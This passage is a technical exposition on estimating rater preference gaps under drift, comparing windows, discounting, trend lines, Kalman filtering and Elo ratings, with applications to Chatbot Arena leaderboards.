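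How often this condition holds in practice depends on volume. Chen and colleagues measured a trend of zero in the Chatbot Arena votes of 2024, and even a trend two standard errors from that estimate would be only about 0.01 logits a month. At 100 comparisons a day, the best window for that drift would be roughly 90 days, so pooling three months of data would be close to ideal. At 10,000 comparisons a day, it would be 19 days. Slow drift that a small project can ignore may matter to a large one, because the large project's estimates have much less random error.

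### The limit when only the speed is known

So far the gap has moved in one direction at a constant rate. A weaker assumption is that it changes by at most Δ per comparison, in either direction. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, analyse this case for the average of any bounded quantity, such as the share of votes for A. The latest k observations can differ from the present by at most (k−1)Δ, and the random error of their average is of order 1/√k. Balancing the two gives a window of order Δ^(−2/3) and an error of order Δ^(1/3). These are the same powers as for steady drift, because steady movement in one direction at the maximum rate is the worst case for any window. W* is therefore also the safest window length when only the maximum rate is known.

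Han and colleagues credit a 1997 paper by Barve and Long with showing that the order Δ^(1/3) can't be improved, so no other weighting would achieve a better order than a window does. The earlier conference version, Barve and Long (1996), *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, concerns algorithms that learn to sort examples into two classes while the source of the examples changes. To stay within ε of the best achievable error rate, the change between examples can be at most of order ε³/d, where d measures how flexible the class of candidate rules is. The paper also proves that a drift smaller than this by a logarithmic factor is slow enough. Equivalently, a drift of Δ per example leaves an excess error of order (dΔ)^(1/3).

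The running example shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose the gap was constant until 928 comparisons ago and has since moved by 0.0001 per comparison, but nobody knows in which direction. The two possible histories end 0.186 logits apart, but they imply nearly the same probabilities for raters' answers until near the end. Even the ideal statistical test would pick the wrong history about one time in five. Any estimate is at least 0.093 logits from one of the two possible present gaps, so no method can reliably achieve an error much below the best window's 0.080.

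Karlé and Tyagi (2021), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model*, prove a matching rate for Bradley-Terry comparisons among many items. They assume that each pair's win probability changes at a limited speed, combine the comparisons from a neighbourhood of dates around the target, and calculate scores from a random walk among the items. The walk moves from one item to another with probability proportional to how often the second beat the first, so it visits stronger items more often. With T collection dates in a fixed period, the best neighbourhood contains on the order of T^(2/3) dates and the error is of order T^(−1/3). With eight times as many collection dates, the best neighbourhood therefore contains four times as many dates and covers half as much calendar time, as in the formula for W*. If the win probabilities never change, the best neighbourhood is the whole archive and the error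 falls faster, as T^(−1/2).

With more than two items, Karlé and Tyagi's analysis also requires the comparisons in the window to link all the items, directly or through others. If raters compared A only with B and C only with D, we couldn't tell whether A beats C, however much data we had. The comparisons on any one date can leave such gaps, but the window must be long enough to close them. When each date covers few pairs, this can set a minimum window length regardless of the drift.

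### Fitting a trend line

If the drift is steady, the developer can do better than the bounded-speed limit by also estimating the slope. *Understanding exponential smoothing via kernel regression* (Gijbels, Pope and Wand, 1999) places discounted averages in a framework that makes this option clear. Kernel regression estimates a curve at a chosen point by fitting a simple function to the observations around it, giving more weight to nearer ones. Exponential smoothing, the forecasting name for a discounted average, is the simplest case, in which the function is a constant and the weights fall off exponentially into the past and are zero for the future.

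A constant is a poor choice at the edge of the data, where no newer observations offset the older ones. Richardson (2003), in *Exponential Smoothing of Time Series and Kernel Regression*, a summary of the paper by Gijbels and colleagues, notes that forecasting always means smoothing at this edge and that a local line does better there than a local constant. For preference data, fitting the line means replacing the constant gap in the likelihood with a − bk for a comparison of age k. The fitted a then estimates the present gap, and the fitted b estimates the drift per comparison.

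The price of the line is extra variance. With L equally weighted comparisons, the fitted line passes through their average at the middle of the window, where the variance is σ²/L. Its slope has a variance of 12σ²/L³. To reach the present, the line has to extend L/2 comparisons beyond the middle, which multiplies the slope's variance by L²/4 and so adds 3σ²/L. The total is

variance of the line at the newest comparison ≈ 4σ²/L

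or four times the variance of a plain average over the same window. The weights behind this estimate fall from about 4/L for the newest comparison to zero two thirds of the way back, and then to −2/L for the oldest.

The fitted line beats the best window when its variance is below the window's mean squared error of 3σ²/(2W*). This requires L to exceed 8W*/3, which is about 2,500 comparisons in the running example, or 25 days of constant slope. A line fitted to the latest 928 comparisons has a random error of 0.13 logits and is worse than their plain average. A line fitted to all 10,000 has no bias in this example and a random error of 0.04 logits, half the typical error of the best window.

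That last figure holds only because the example's drift never changes, so it is a weaker argument for the line than it seems. Suppose the drift reverses on day 100 and the gap begins to fall by 0.01 a day. A line fitted to the latest 10,000 comparisons keeps part of the old upward slope for weeks. By day 133 the true gap has dropped to 0.17, but the line's expected estimate is still 0.46, compared with 0.21 for the 928-comparison window. A line fitted to 2,500 comparisons overshoots by at most 0.07 logits, about eight days after the reversal, but a line that short was barely better than the window even under steady drift. Other patterns of drift further weaken the case for fitting a line to many comparisons.

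A path's slope can also change smoothly, which is a middle case between perfectly straight and freely turning paths. According to the formulas in Richardson's summary, the best width for a local line then shrinks as T^(−1/5) as data accumulate, more slowly than the T^(−1/3) for a constant. The typical error falls as T^(−2/5), so eight times as much data would reduce it by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2 for a constant. This doesn't contradict the limit found by Barve and Long, because their assumption also allows sudden turns. The improvement is small, and the developer gets it only if preferences don't turn abruptly.

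Forecasters have used discounted trend lines for decades. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to Robert Brown, who was working on a submarine-tracking device for the US Navy in 1944. The device estimated a submarine's velocity as well as its position, so that a destroyer could aim depth charges ahead of the submarine. Brown's later method, double exponential smoothing, fits a straight line with exponentially discounted weights. With a discount factor near 1, its variance is about 2.5 times that of a plain discounted average with the same factor. Nau describes a simpler correction that adds a constant to the moving average. If the developer knows the drift rate from some other source, adding the drift rate times the mean age of the data removes the lag without increasing the variance, though any error in the assumed rate biases the estimate.

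Trend lines matter most when the estimate is for a later date, such as day 130 for a model whose training data end on day 100. If the drift continues, the 928-comparison window has an expected error of −0.35 logits on day 130. Shortening the window helps very little, because it doesn't correct for drift in the 30 days after collection ends. Even the best length for this target, about 355 comparisons, reduces the typical error only from 0.35 to 0.34. A line fitted to all 10,000 comparisons and extended to day 130 has a random error of 0.06 and no bias. But if the drift stops on day 100, the line is 0.3 logits too high, whereas the window is only 0.05 too low.

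A damped trend is a compromise between these two bets. The forecast starts with the estimated slope and reduces it by a constant factor at each further step. With a daily factor of 0.95, the forecast for day 130 is 0.65, which is 0.15 too low if the drift continues and 0.15 too high if it stops. Gardner concluded from research up to 2005 that applying a damped trend to every series was difficult to beat. The evidence came from forecasting competitions and inventory data, where trends often persist for a while and then fade. It is an open question whether rater preferences do the same, so a developer would need to test the damping factor on later comparisons before relying on it.

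## Random change, sudden reversals and cycles

A trend line helps only while the drift keeps its direction. Preferences can also wander with no lasting direction, change suddenly after an event, or rise and fall with the seasons. A window and a discounted fit with equal effective sample sizes are equally accurate under steady drift, but not under these other patterns. In this section, W is the effective sample size of both, so 1−γ is about 2/W.

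### Random walks

In a random walk, the gap takes a small random step after every comparison. The steps are independent, with mean zero and variance q. Their variances add, so over k comparisons the gap typically moves by √(qk). If q is 0.0001 in the running example, the gap typically moves 0.01 logits per comparison, 0.1 in a day and 1 in 100 days. The 100-day total is the same as under steady drift, but the direction is unpredictable.

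A step changes only the answers that come after it. Older answers still reflect the gap before the step, so the estimate misses a fraction of the step equal to their total weight. For a step j comparisons ago, this fraction is about 1−j/W with a window and γ^j with discounting. Because the steps are independent, the squared misses add up without cross terms, and the mean squared error from drift is

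window: q Σ (1−j/W)² ≈ qW/3

discounting: q Σ γ^(2j) ≈ qW/4

Discounting has the smaller error because it gives the newest comparisons about twice the weight that a window does, so at first it responds to a new step about twice as fast. It takes longer to adjust fully, but by then the remaining error is small, and squaring reduces its contribution further.

Adding the noise variance σ²/W and minimising the total over W gives the best memory in each case. For a window it is W = √3·σ/√q, with a mean squared error of 1.155σ√q. For discounting it is W = 2σ/√q, with a mean squared error of σ√q. The best window is about 15% worse than the best discounting in mean squared error and 7% worse in typical error. *Optimal Moving Average Estimation of Noisy Random Walks* (Haeri, Soleimani and Jerath, 2022) derives the exact best window, √(3σ²/q + ½), which differs noticeably from the approximation above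 only when the best window is a few observations long.

| Weighting | Comparisons (effective) | Error² from drift | Error² from noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best window | 346 | 0.0115 | 0.0116 | 0.152 |
| Best discounting | 400 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.141 |
| Window tuned for steady drift | 928 | 0.0309 | 0.0043 | 0.188 |
| Discounting tuned for steady drift | 928 | 0.0232 | 0.0043 | 0.166 |
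| Pooled | 10,000 | 0.3333 | 0.0004 | 0.578 |

The lowest of these typical errors, 0.141, is well above the 0.080 that the best window achieved under steady drift, although the gap moves about as far in 100 days in both cases. Under steady drift, the gap changed by 0.04 logits in the latest four days. Under the random walk, it typically changes by 0.2 logits in four days, but many of these steps later cancel out. Recent comparisons therefore go out of date faster under the random walk, which raises the error and makes the best memory shorter.

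### The square-root law

Under steady drift, the best memory follows a cube-root law because the squared bias grows as W², but under a random walk the squared bias grows only as W. Balancing a term in W against σ²/W gives a best memory proportional to σ/√q. If the random steps become ten times smaller, the best memory becomes ten times longer, compared with 4.6 times longer when steady drift slows by the same factor.

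Extra data also helps less under random change. If the gap's random changes add variance Q per day and there are n comparisons a day, the variance added per comparison is q = Q/n. Collecting four times as many comparisons a day doubles the best memory in comparisons and halves it in days. The typical error falls only as the fourth root of n, so halving it takes sixteen times the data, twice as much as under steady drift.

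Choosing the wrong memory length raises the error less than before. A memory c times the best length multiplies the mean squared error by (c + 1/c)/2. Doubling and halving the length therefore both raise the error by 25%, and there is no longer any reason to prefer a memory that is too short over one that is too long.

Real drift may combine a steady part with a random one. Singh shows that for discounting the two contributions add, giving qW/4 + v²W²/4 in the notation here. The random part contributes more when the memory is shorter than q/v². With q and v both at 0.0001, that limit is 10,000 comparisons, so a developer using a memory of a few hundred could ignore the steady part. Even an obvious upward trend in a chart of the archive might therefore be a poor guide to the best memory.

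### Why discounting is optimal for a random walk

When the quantity being estimated follows a random walk and is observed with independent noise, discounting beats every other weighting of past observations, including the window. This result came from economics. In 1956 Milton Friedman proposed that consumers predict their future income from an exponentially weighted average of past income, but he justified the weights only informally. In a 1960 paper, John Muth asked what kind of income would make Friedman's rule the best possible forecast. *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, an online economics lecture from QuantEcon, explains that the answer is this kind of noisy random walk.

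The lecture derives Muth's answer using the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving quantity from noisy observations by repeating two steps. Let V be the error variance of the current estimate just before a new comparison arrives.

1. The filter averages the old estimate with the new observation, whose noise variance is σ². The average with the least variance gives the new observation a weight of K = V/(V+σ²), and the error variance falls to Kσ².
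2. The true gap then takes another random step, which adds q to the error variance.

After enough comparisons, the reduction in the first step equals the increase in the second, and V stops changing. It then satisfies V = Kσ² + q, and so K settles at a constant value too, close to √q/σ when q is small. From then on,

new estimate = (1−K) · old estimate + K · new observation

Each of these updates multiplies the weight of every earlier observation by 1−K, so an observation that is k steps old has weight K(1−K)^k. This is exponential discounting with γ = 1−K. In the running example K is 0.005, so the best discount factor is 0.995 and a comparison's weight halves every 1.4 days.

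QuantEcon works through a case where the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The filter's steady weight is 0.181, and its error variance is 5.52 before each observation and so 4.52 after it. Haeri and colleagues' formula gives a best window of nine observations for the same series, with a mean squared error of 5.30, which is 17% higher than the filter's 4.52.

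The best discount factor depends only on the ratio of q to σ². *Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013) gives the exact formula, then lets the ratio change over time, so the best discount factor changes too. A changing ratio seems realistic for preference data, because opinions about how an assistant should discuss an election may hardly move for a year and then shift every week.

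If the steps and the noise follow normal distributions, no method has a smaller mean squared error than discounting. Otherwise discounting is only the best weighted average, and a method that reacts differently to large surprises may do better. Single answers are far from normal, since each is either A or B, but this matters little when the memory holds hundreds of them. The distribution of the steps matters more, because it is far from normal when preferences change in rare, large jumps.

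The filter's weight on the newest comparison also takes time to become constant. With no prior information, the filter weights its early observations nearly equally, as pooling does. In the running example, this weight comes within 4% of its final value after about 400 comparisons. If a developer applies the final discount factor from the first day without rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the early estimates will be pulled towards the software's initial value.

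For a random walk, Muth's rule is also the best forecast at any horizon, since future steps average zero. The developer's best guess for day 130 is the same as for day 100, and fitting a trend line only adds noise. But thirty more days of steps raise the typical error from 0.14 logits at day 100 to 0.57 at day 130, and no weighting of past comparisons can prevent that.

### Jumps

A news story or a new group of raters may move the gap in a single day. Suppose it jumps by D and stays there. After j further comparisons, the estimate still misses D times the weight on comparisons from before the jump:

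- With a window the remaining bias is D(1−j/W), and it is zero once j reaches W.
- With discounting it is Dγ^j, which is still 13.5% of D when j reaches W.
- With a pool that already held N₀ comparisons it is D·N₀/(N₀+j).

Suppose the gap in the running example stays at −0.5 until day 50 and then jumps to +0.5. These are the remaining biases, in logits, for a pool and for the two weightings with an effective sample size of 928.

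| Days since the jump | Pooled | Window | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 |

The discounted estimate is closer to the new preference until about 0.8W comparisons after the jump, and the windowed estimate is closer after that. The choice depends on whether a developer cares more about a quick partial correction or about a date by which the old preference has gone completely. The window's cut-off also makes guarantees easier to prove. Russac and colleagues treat a window as free of bias once it lies wholly after a change. For discounting, they need a waiting time of ln(1/(1−γ))/(1−γ) comparisons, after which the old data's weight has shrunk to about that of one new comparison. At the discount factor in the table, this takes 29 days, three times as long as the window.

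If the estimate must completely ignore comparisons more than W back, equal weights also give the lowest variance. *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing* explains that when every input is equally noisy, favouring any of them can only increase the noise in the average. Discounting matches the window's variance only by using comparisons from before the window.

### Exact reversals

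The most harmful jump is a reversal, in which raters who preferred A come to prefer B by the same margin. Until the estimate changes sign, a language model trained on it learns to give the answer that raters now like less. The expected estimate changes sign once the comparisons made after the reversal hold more than half the weight. This takes W/2 comparisons for a window, about 0.35W for discounting and N₀ for a pool. These numbers don't depend on how strong the preference was. A change from 90% to 10% is symmetric around one half, so the bend in the Bradley-Terry curve doesn't affect when the estimate crosses zero.

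After a reversal, with an effective sample size of 928, the windowed estimate changes sign in 4.6 days and the discounted estimate in 3.2 days. The 3.2 days is the discount's half-life, the time it takes for the old data's share of the weight to fall by half. At a constant volume of data, a pooled estimate that had been growing for 50 days takes another 50 to change sign, and one that had been growing for two years takes another two years. The more evidence the pool contains when the reversal happens, the longer its estimate stays wrong, even though a developer might see pooling as the cautious option.

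Random error adds a little to the delay before the estimate's sign is reliable. For a change from −0.5 to +0.5, the expected estimate exceeds zero by twice its random error after about 5.9 days with the window, 4.6 days with discounting and 58 days with the pool.

Russac and colleagues simulated reversals with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the results of its own choices. The two-part parameter that set the true rewards reversed after 1,000 rounds, turned in a new direction after 2,000, and reversed again after 3,000. Averaged over 500 runs, the windowed and discounted fits followed all the changes, while the equal-weight fit learned the first value well and then failed to adapt. The arithmetic above suggests why. With evenly drawn observations, an equal-weight fit would need 1,000 rounds after the first reversal to get back to zero, and by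 then the parameter was changing again.

Their second test is closer to preference data. In each of 2,000 rounds, the algorithm saw the medical records of two patients, one with diabetes and one without, and earned a reward for picking the patient with diabetes. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the two groups. Both forgetting methods recovered much faster than the equal-weight fit. The reversal was artificial, as are those simulated in experiments with language-model data, and real preferences rarely reverse so completely. The tests show how the estimators respond to a reversal, but not how often a developer should expect one.

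### How long the memory should be when jumps recur

If the developer knows when the jump happened, the natural choice is to pool only the data collected since then. This estimate has no bias and a variance of σ²/j. After a small jump, old data may still be worth keeping for a short while, because the new comparisons alone beat a large old pool only when σ²/j is less than D², so j must exceed σ²/D². This takes four comparisons for a jump of 1 logit, but 400, or four days, for a jump of 0.1.

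The best memory is therefore short just after a jump and grows until the next one. *Measuring the functional connectome "on-the-fly"* (2015), a paper on tracking brain activity from scans, makes this point about both windows and discounting. Any fixed memory length is a compromise between what works just after a jump and what works long after one.

We can calculate that compromise when jumps come at random. Suppose a jump arrives every J comparisons on average, with a typical size of D and an equal chance of going up or down. The long-run average squared error is then exactly the same as for a random walk, with D²/J in place of q. One jump of 1 logit every 100 days gives D²/J = 0.0001, which matches the random-walk example, so the best effective sample size for discounting is again 400 and the average typical error is 0.141.

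But the errors are distributed very differently over time. For most of the 100 days, the typical error is 0.1 and comes only from noise. For a few days after each jump, the error is several times larger. A developer who knew the dates of the jumps could make much more accurate estimates in the quiet periods, since 50 days of pooled comparisons have a random error of only 0.028. So when preferences move in rare jumps, finding the jumps improves the estimate more than tuning the discount factor does.

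In bandit theory, Russac and colleagues recommend a memory proportional to the 2/3 power of the average time between jumps, whereas the calculation above gives the 1/2 power. The rules differ because Russac and colleagues minimise the total reward lost through bad choices, and their bound makes that loss proportional to the error instead of its square. This gives noise relatively more weight and so favours a longer memory. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (Russac, Faury and colleagues, 2021) also considers the case in which the best option always leads the next by some minimum amount. Small errors then seldom change the choice, and the recommended memory follows the 1/2 power.

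A more cautious rule assumes nothing about the pattern of change. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) bounds a window's error by the sum of all the changes inside it plus the noise. If the parameter moves by a total of B over T rounds, in any mixture of drift and jumps, the paper's window is proportional to (T/B)^(2/3). No method can improve on the resulting guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

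The rule is much too cautious for a random walk, because B includes every step even when later steps cancel it. In the running example, the steps add up to about 80 logits of movement over 10,000 comparisons, although the gap typically ends only 1 logit from where it began. At that average speed of 0.008 logits per comparison, the steady-drift formula gives a window of 50 comparisons, whereas the best window was 346. To protect against every possible pattern, the developer would have to discard most of the useful data.

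### Cycles

Some changes repeat in cycles. For example, users may prefer shorter answers on working days, or judge travel advice differently in summer and winter. Suppose the gap follows a regular wave that reaches S logits on either side of its average and repeats every C comparisons. Every weighting turns this into a smaller, later wave of the same length in the estimate.

For a window, the size follows from pairing comparisons at equal distances on either side of the window's midpoint. Two points at a distance b from the midpoint average to the midpoint's value times cos(2πb/C). Averaging that cosine over the whole window gives

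share of the swing passed on = sin(πW/C) / (πW/C)

The estimate therefore shows the cycle as it was W/2 comparisons ago, reduced by this factor.

With discounting, each new comparison moves the estimate by about 2/W of its distance from the true gap. The true gap therefore equals the estimate plus W/2 times the estimate's rate of change. A wave and its rate of change peak a quarter of a cycle apart, so their sizes combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

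share of the swing passed on = 1 / √(1 + (πW/C)²)

The delay is (C/2π)·arctan(πW/C). It is close to the mean age when the memory is short compared with the cycle, and it is never more than a quarter of a cycle.

The table applies both formulas to a yearly cycle, assuming a constant number of comparisons per day. The error column compares the estimate's typical error from the cycle with the typical error from always reporting the yearly average.

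| Effective memory | Window: swing passed on | Delay | Relative error | Discounting: swing passed on | Delay | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | 15 days | 0.26 | 97% | 15 days | 0.25 |
| 90 days | 90% | 45 days | 0.72 | 79% | 38 days | 0.61 |
| Half a year | 64% | 91 days | 1.19 | 54% | 58 days | 0.84 |
| One year | 0 | none to measure | 1.00 | 30% | 73 days | 0.95 |

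A half-year window is worse than no tracking because it reproduces much of the swing a quarter of a year late, so the estimate peaks when the true gap has already fallen back to its average. The worst window is about 0.65 of a cycle long, with a relative error of 1.26. Discounting never does worse than the yearly average, because its delay is shorter and it shrinks the swing as the delay grows.

A window exactly one cycle long passes on none of the swing, because it always contains one complete rise and fall. The same is true of a window covering any whole number of cycles. If volume varies within the cycle, the estimate still doesn't swing, but it settles on an average that gives more weight to busy periods. A pool covering many cycles behaves like a very long window. It passes on at most C/(πN) of the swing, which is 13% after two and a half years of a yearly cycle, and otherwise reflects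 the average.

Whether that is a fault depends on the target date. If people will use a language model throughout the coming year, the yearly average may be a better target than preferences in the last month of data collection.

Short cycles are usually a nuisance, and a window can remove them with little added error. In the steady-drift example, the best window was 9.3 days. If preferences also had a weekly cycle, about a fifth of the weekly swing would remain in that window's estimate, inverted relative to the cycle at the window's midpoint. Shortening the window to exactly seven days removes the cycle and raises the typical error only from 0.080 to 0.083. Discounting can't remove the cycle completely at any setting, and with the same effective sample size as the 9.3-day window, it would leave 23% of the weekly swing in the estimate.

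An estimate can follow a cycle, rather than average it out, only if its memory is a small fraction of the cycle's length. Over a few days, a yearly cycle is nearly steady drift, so the cube-root law applies with the cycle's root-mean-square speed, √2·πS/C, where S is the swing and C is the cycle's length. For a swing of 0.5 logits and 100 comparisons a day, the best window is 13 days and the typical error is 0.068.

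A developer who knows the cycle's length can use old data by adding a seasonal term to the model. Fitting an average and a wave of known length to N comparisons takes three parameters, and the fitted gap at any date has a variance of about 3σ²/N. Two years of data would give a random error of 0.013, a fifth of the best window's typical error. This accuracy depends on next year's wave matching the last two, and two repetitions are weak evidence that it will.

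Gardner describes a more flexible forecasting approach that keeps a separate correction for each point in the cycle and smooths each one over time. One version handles half-hourly electricity demand with both a daily and a weekly cycle. The approach suits short cycles best, because each correction is updated only once per cycle. If preferences followed a yearly pattern, the developer would get only one new observation of each season per year.

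### The patterns compared

N₀ is the number of comparisons in the pool when a jump or reversal occurs, and j is the number collected since. The pool's entries apply to a pool that covers the whole archive of N comparisons.

| Drift pattern and measure | Pooled | Window | Discounting | Best memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern: variance | σ²/N | σ²/W | σ²/W | Depends on the drift |
| No drift: bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whole archive |
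| Steady drift: bias | −vN/2 | −vW/2 | −vW/2 | (2σ²/v²)^(1/3) for both |
| Random walk: mean squared bias | qN/3 | qW/3 | qW/4 | Window 1.73σ/√q, discounting 2σ/√q |
| One jump: size of remaining bias | D·N₀/(N₀+j) | D(1−j/W), then 0 | Dγ^j | Everything since the jump, once j exceeds σ²/D² |
| Random jumps: mean squared bias | D²N/(3J) | D²W/(3J) | D²W/(4J) | Window 1.73σ√J/D, discounting 2σ√J/D |
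| Exact reversal: comparisons until the sign is right | N₀ | W/2 | 0.35W | Everything since the reversal |
| Cycle: share of swing passed on | At most C/(πN) | sin(πW/C)/(πW/C) | 1/√(1+(πW/C)²) | For the present, a small fraction of C; for the average, a window of exactly C |

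## Ratings updated after every comparison

To update a window or a discounted fit, a developer has to keep the recent comparisons and run the fit again. Chess federations do neither. In the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised in 1959, they keep one number per player and change it after each game:

new rating = old rating + K(result − expected result)

After each game, the Elo system changes a player's rating by K × (result − expected result). The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the chance of winning implied by the two players' current ratings. The loser's rating falls by as many points as the winner's rises. K, the K-factor, sets how far one game can move a rating. With K = 20, beating an equal opponent earns 10 points, and beating an opponent who had a 95% chance of winning earns 19.

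### One step up the likelihood

The expected result is the Bradley-Terry probability in different units:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)/s))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and s is the number of rating points in one logit. In chess, a 400-point lead conventionally corresponds to odds of ten to one, so s is 400/ln 10, or about 174.

An Elo update moves both ratings a small step up the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, whose slope for one comparison is x − p, the result minus the expected result. This is stochastic gradient ascent, which uses each comparison for one step and then discards it, instead of finding the ratings that best fit the whole record. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that the match is exact only for the logistic curve. Elo's own version used the normal curve, which is a close approximation.

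*am-ELO* (2025) derives the same equivalence and treats it as a defect, because updating on one vote at a time rarely converges and makes the ratings depend on the order of the votes. It instead fits the ratings by maximum likelihood, which ignores the order. But if preferences drift, the order carries information, and sensitivity to it may be useful.

### Two players

Suppose only A and B play, the true gap between them is θ logits and the estimated gap is d. Both ratings move after each game, so d changes by (2K/s)(x − p). Near equality the Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of 1/4, so x − p is on average a quarter of θ − d. Therefore

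average new gap = old gap + (K/2s) · (θ − old gap)

This update has the same form as the Kalman filter's update for a random walk, so it also discounts earlier games exponentially, with γ = 1 − K/(2s). It needs no stored data, because the old ratings summarise all earlier games.

With K = 20 and s = 174, the forgetting rate K/(2s) is about 0.058 per game. The lag is about 16 games and the effective sample size is about 34, so the random error is 0.34 logits, or 60 points. A K of 20 forgets far too quickly for the running example. Under steady drift, the best discount factor corresponds to a K of about 0.75, and using K = 20 instead would make the typical error more than four times as large. Under the random walk, the best K is still only about 1.7.

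Elo departs from a discounted fit when one side usually wins. At a gap of 3 logits, the curve's slope is only 0.045, and the lag grows from 16 games to about 95. After an exact reversal, a discounted fit with this γ changes sign in about 12 games, however strong the old preference was. Elo also takes about 12 games if the old preference was weak, but about 18 if the gap was 3 logits, because one game can move the gap by at most 2K, or 40 points, and the gap must close 522 points before it changes sign.

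### Many players and slow convergence

Each game corrects the gap between two players' ratings, half by changing one rating and half by changing the other. In a larger league, the players then face different opponents, so each keeps only their own half of the correction. A player's rating therefore approaches its true value at about K/(4s) per game, half the two-player rate.

Szczecinski measures convergence with a time constant of 4s/K matches, after which about 37% of the starting error remains. At K = 20 the time constant is 35 matches, and the usual rule is to wait two or three time constants before trusting the ratings. Once a rating has settled, its variance is sK/2, so doubling K halves the convergence time and doubles the variance. In simulations with 30 players and an average K of 20, the predicted variance was 1,740 and the observed variance was 1,762. The formula was less accurate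 at K = 60, where the predicted variance was 5,220 and the observed variance was 5,807.

Few national football teams play that often. Szczecinski examined 5,719 men's internationals played from June 2018 to July 2024. FIFA, football's governing body, rates these teams with an Elo-style rule. It uses a K of only 5 or 10 for friendlies and a scale of about 260 points per logit, so a team that played only friendlies at K = 10 would have a time constant of 104 matches. After six years, 80% of teams had played less than one time constant of matches, which left more than a third of their starting error, and 98% had played less than two.

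The rating gaps between teams were also still widening. Stretching them by about 45% gave the best predictions for the last 20 months, though it helped very little. A small K can make ratings look reliable when they have simply not moved far from their starting values.

### A bias that remains without drift

Even if skills never change, a rating updated with a constant K keeps fluctuating. Its long-run average also differs from the true skill, because the function that converts rating gaps into win probabilities is nonlinear.

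Suppose the true gap is 1 logit, so that A wins with probability p = 73%. The ratings stop moving on average once the predicted probabilities average 73%. But the logistic curve flattens towards 100%, so overestimating the gap raises the prediction less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The estimated gap must therefore average slightly more than 1 for the predictions to average 73%. The excess is approximately (p − ½) times the variance of the estimated gap, which is about K/s for Elo. This bias is in the opposite direction to that of a pooled fit, which underestimates the gap.

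Cortez and Tossounian (2026), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, simulate the effect with two players of fixed skill. The average rating overstates the stronger player's skill and understates the weaker player's, while the average predicted score is correct. They use a step about 17 times as large as K = 20 on the chess scale to make the difference visible on a plot.

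Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, prove that the predicted win probabilities are unbiased and give upper bounds, proportional to the step size, on the squared bias and the variance of the ratings. They also prove that ratings averaged over a long period come close to the true ones when the step is small. Averaging removes the noise but not the bias, which only a smaller step reduces. If the true ratings drifted, averaging would also add lag.

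This bias is separate from lag. The table lists all errors in logits, calculated with the two-player formulas. The lag error is for the running example's steady drift, and the curve bias is for a constant gap of 1.

| K | Effective sample size | Random error | Lag error | Curve bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 927 | 0.066 | −0.046 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 173 | 0.15 | −0.009 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 34 | 0.34 | −0.002 | 0.027 |
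| 60 | 11 | 0.61 | −0.0005 | 0.080 |

A larger K reduces the lag error but increases the curve bias. The lag error disappears some time after the drift stops, while the curve bias remains no matter how many games follow. At every K in the table, the random error is much larger than the curve bias, so the bias matters mainly to someone who averages many ratings or needs to know the size of the gap itself.

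Under any pattern of drift, Elo's average prediction error for each player also shrinks towards zero as games accumulate, as long as the ratings stay bounded. This is because each change in a rating is K times a prediction error, so a player's errors add up to the total change in rating divided by K. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proves the result for each player's predicted win rate and demonstrates it on Chatbot Arena votes.

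The guarantee covers only the average over the whole sequence. A lagging rating can satisfy it even if it is too low while a player improves and too high while the player declines. In the running example the gap only rises, so these errors don't cancel within the 100 days. With K = 0.75, the predictions are too low by about 1.1 percentage points on average. A pooled fit matches the average of its own archive exactly, even though it is off by half a logit on day 100.

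### Why Chatbot Arena stopped using Elo

Chatbot Arena ranked language models by online Elo from its launch in May 2023. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces code from the site's public notebook with K = 4. Szczecinski suggests confidently calling one player better only when the two ratings differ by at least √(Ks), which is 26 points for K = 4. Five models on the site's December 2023 leaderboard were within 16 points of each other. bryanyzhu's *Blog posts* mention the site's demonstration that processing the same votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

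LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December post by the group then operating the leaderboard, gives the reasons for its change of method. The operators had tried to find a K that kept the ratings stable but let new models climb quickly. When that didn't work well enough, they shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and ran Elo on each. They then replaced this with a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes. They held the full history, so they didn't need to update ratings one game at a time, and most of the models were static, so their performance shouldn't change. They acknowledged that companies may alter hosted models without notice, and they tried to pin specific versions.

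The votes had already been shuffled, so an old vote was as likely as a new one to come last, and averaging over many orders gave nearly a pooled estimate. This explains why LMSYS found almost the same ranking after the switch. The clearest improvement was in the confidence intervals, which had been too wide because they reflected the noise of a single Elo run.

Pooling produces much less noisy ratings than running Elo in date order. With K = 4 and many opponents, a model's Elo rating is about as precise as an estimate from 350 votes, while GPT-4-0613 had 11,944. If all its opponents were about as strong as it was and their ratings were known exactly, using every vote would reduce the random error from about 19 points to 3.

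The site, now run by the company Arena, still pools votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind its leaderboards, fits a Bradley-Terry model with optional terms for features such as answer style. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the fit has weighted each battle since July 2025 in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear. This compensates for new and retired models having fewer votes.

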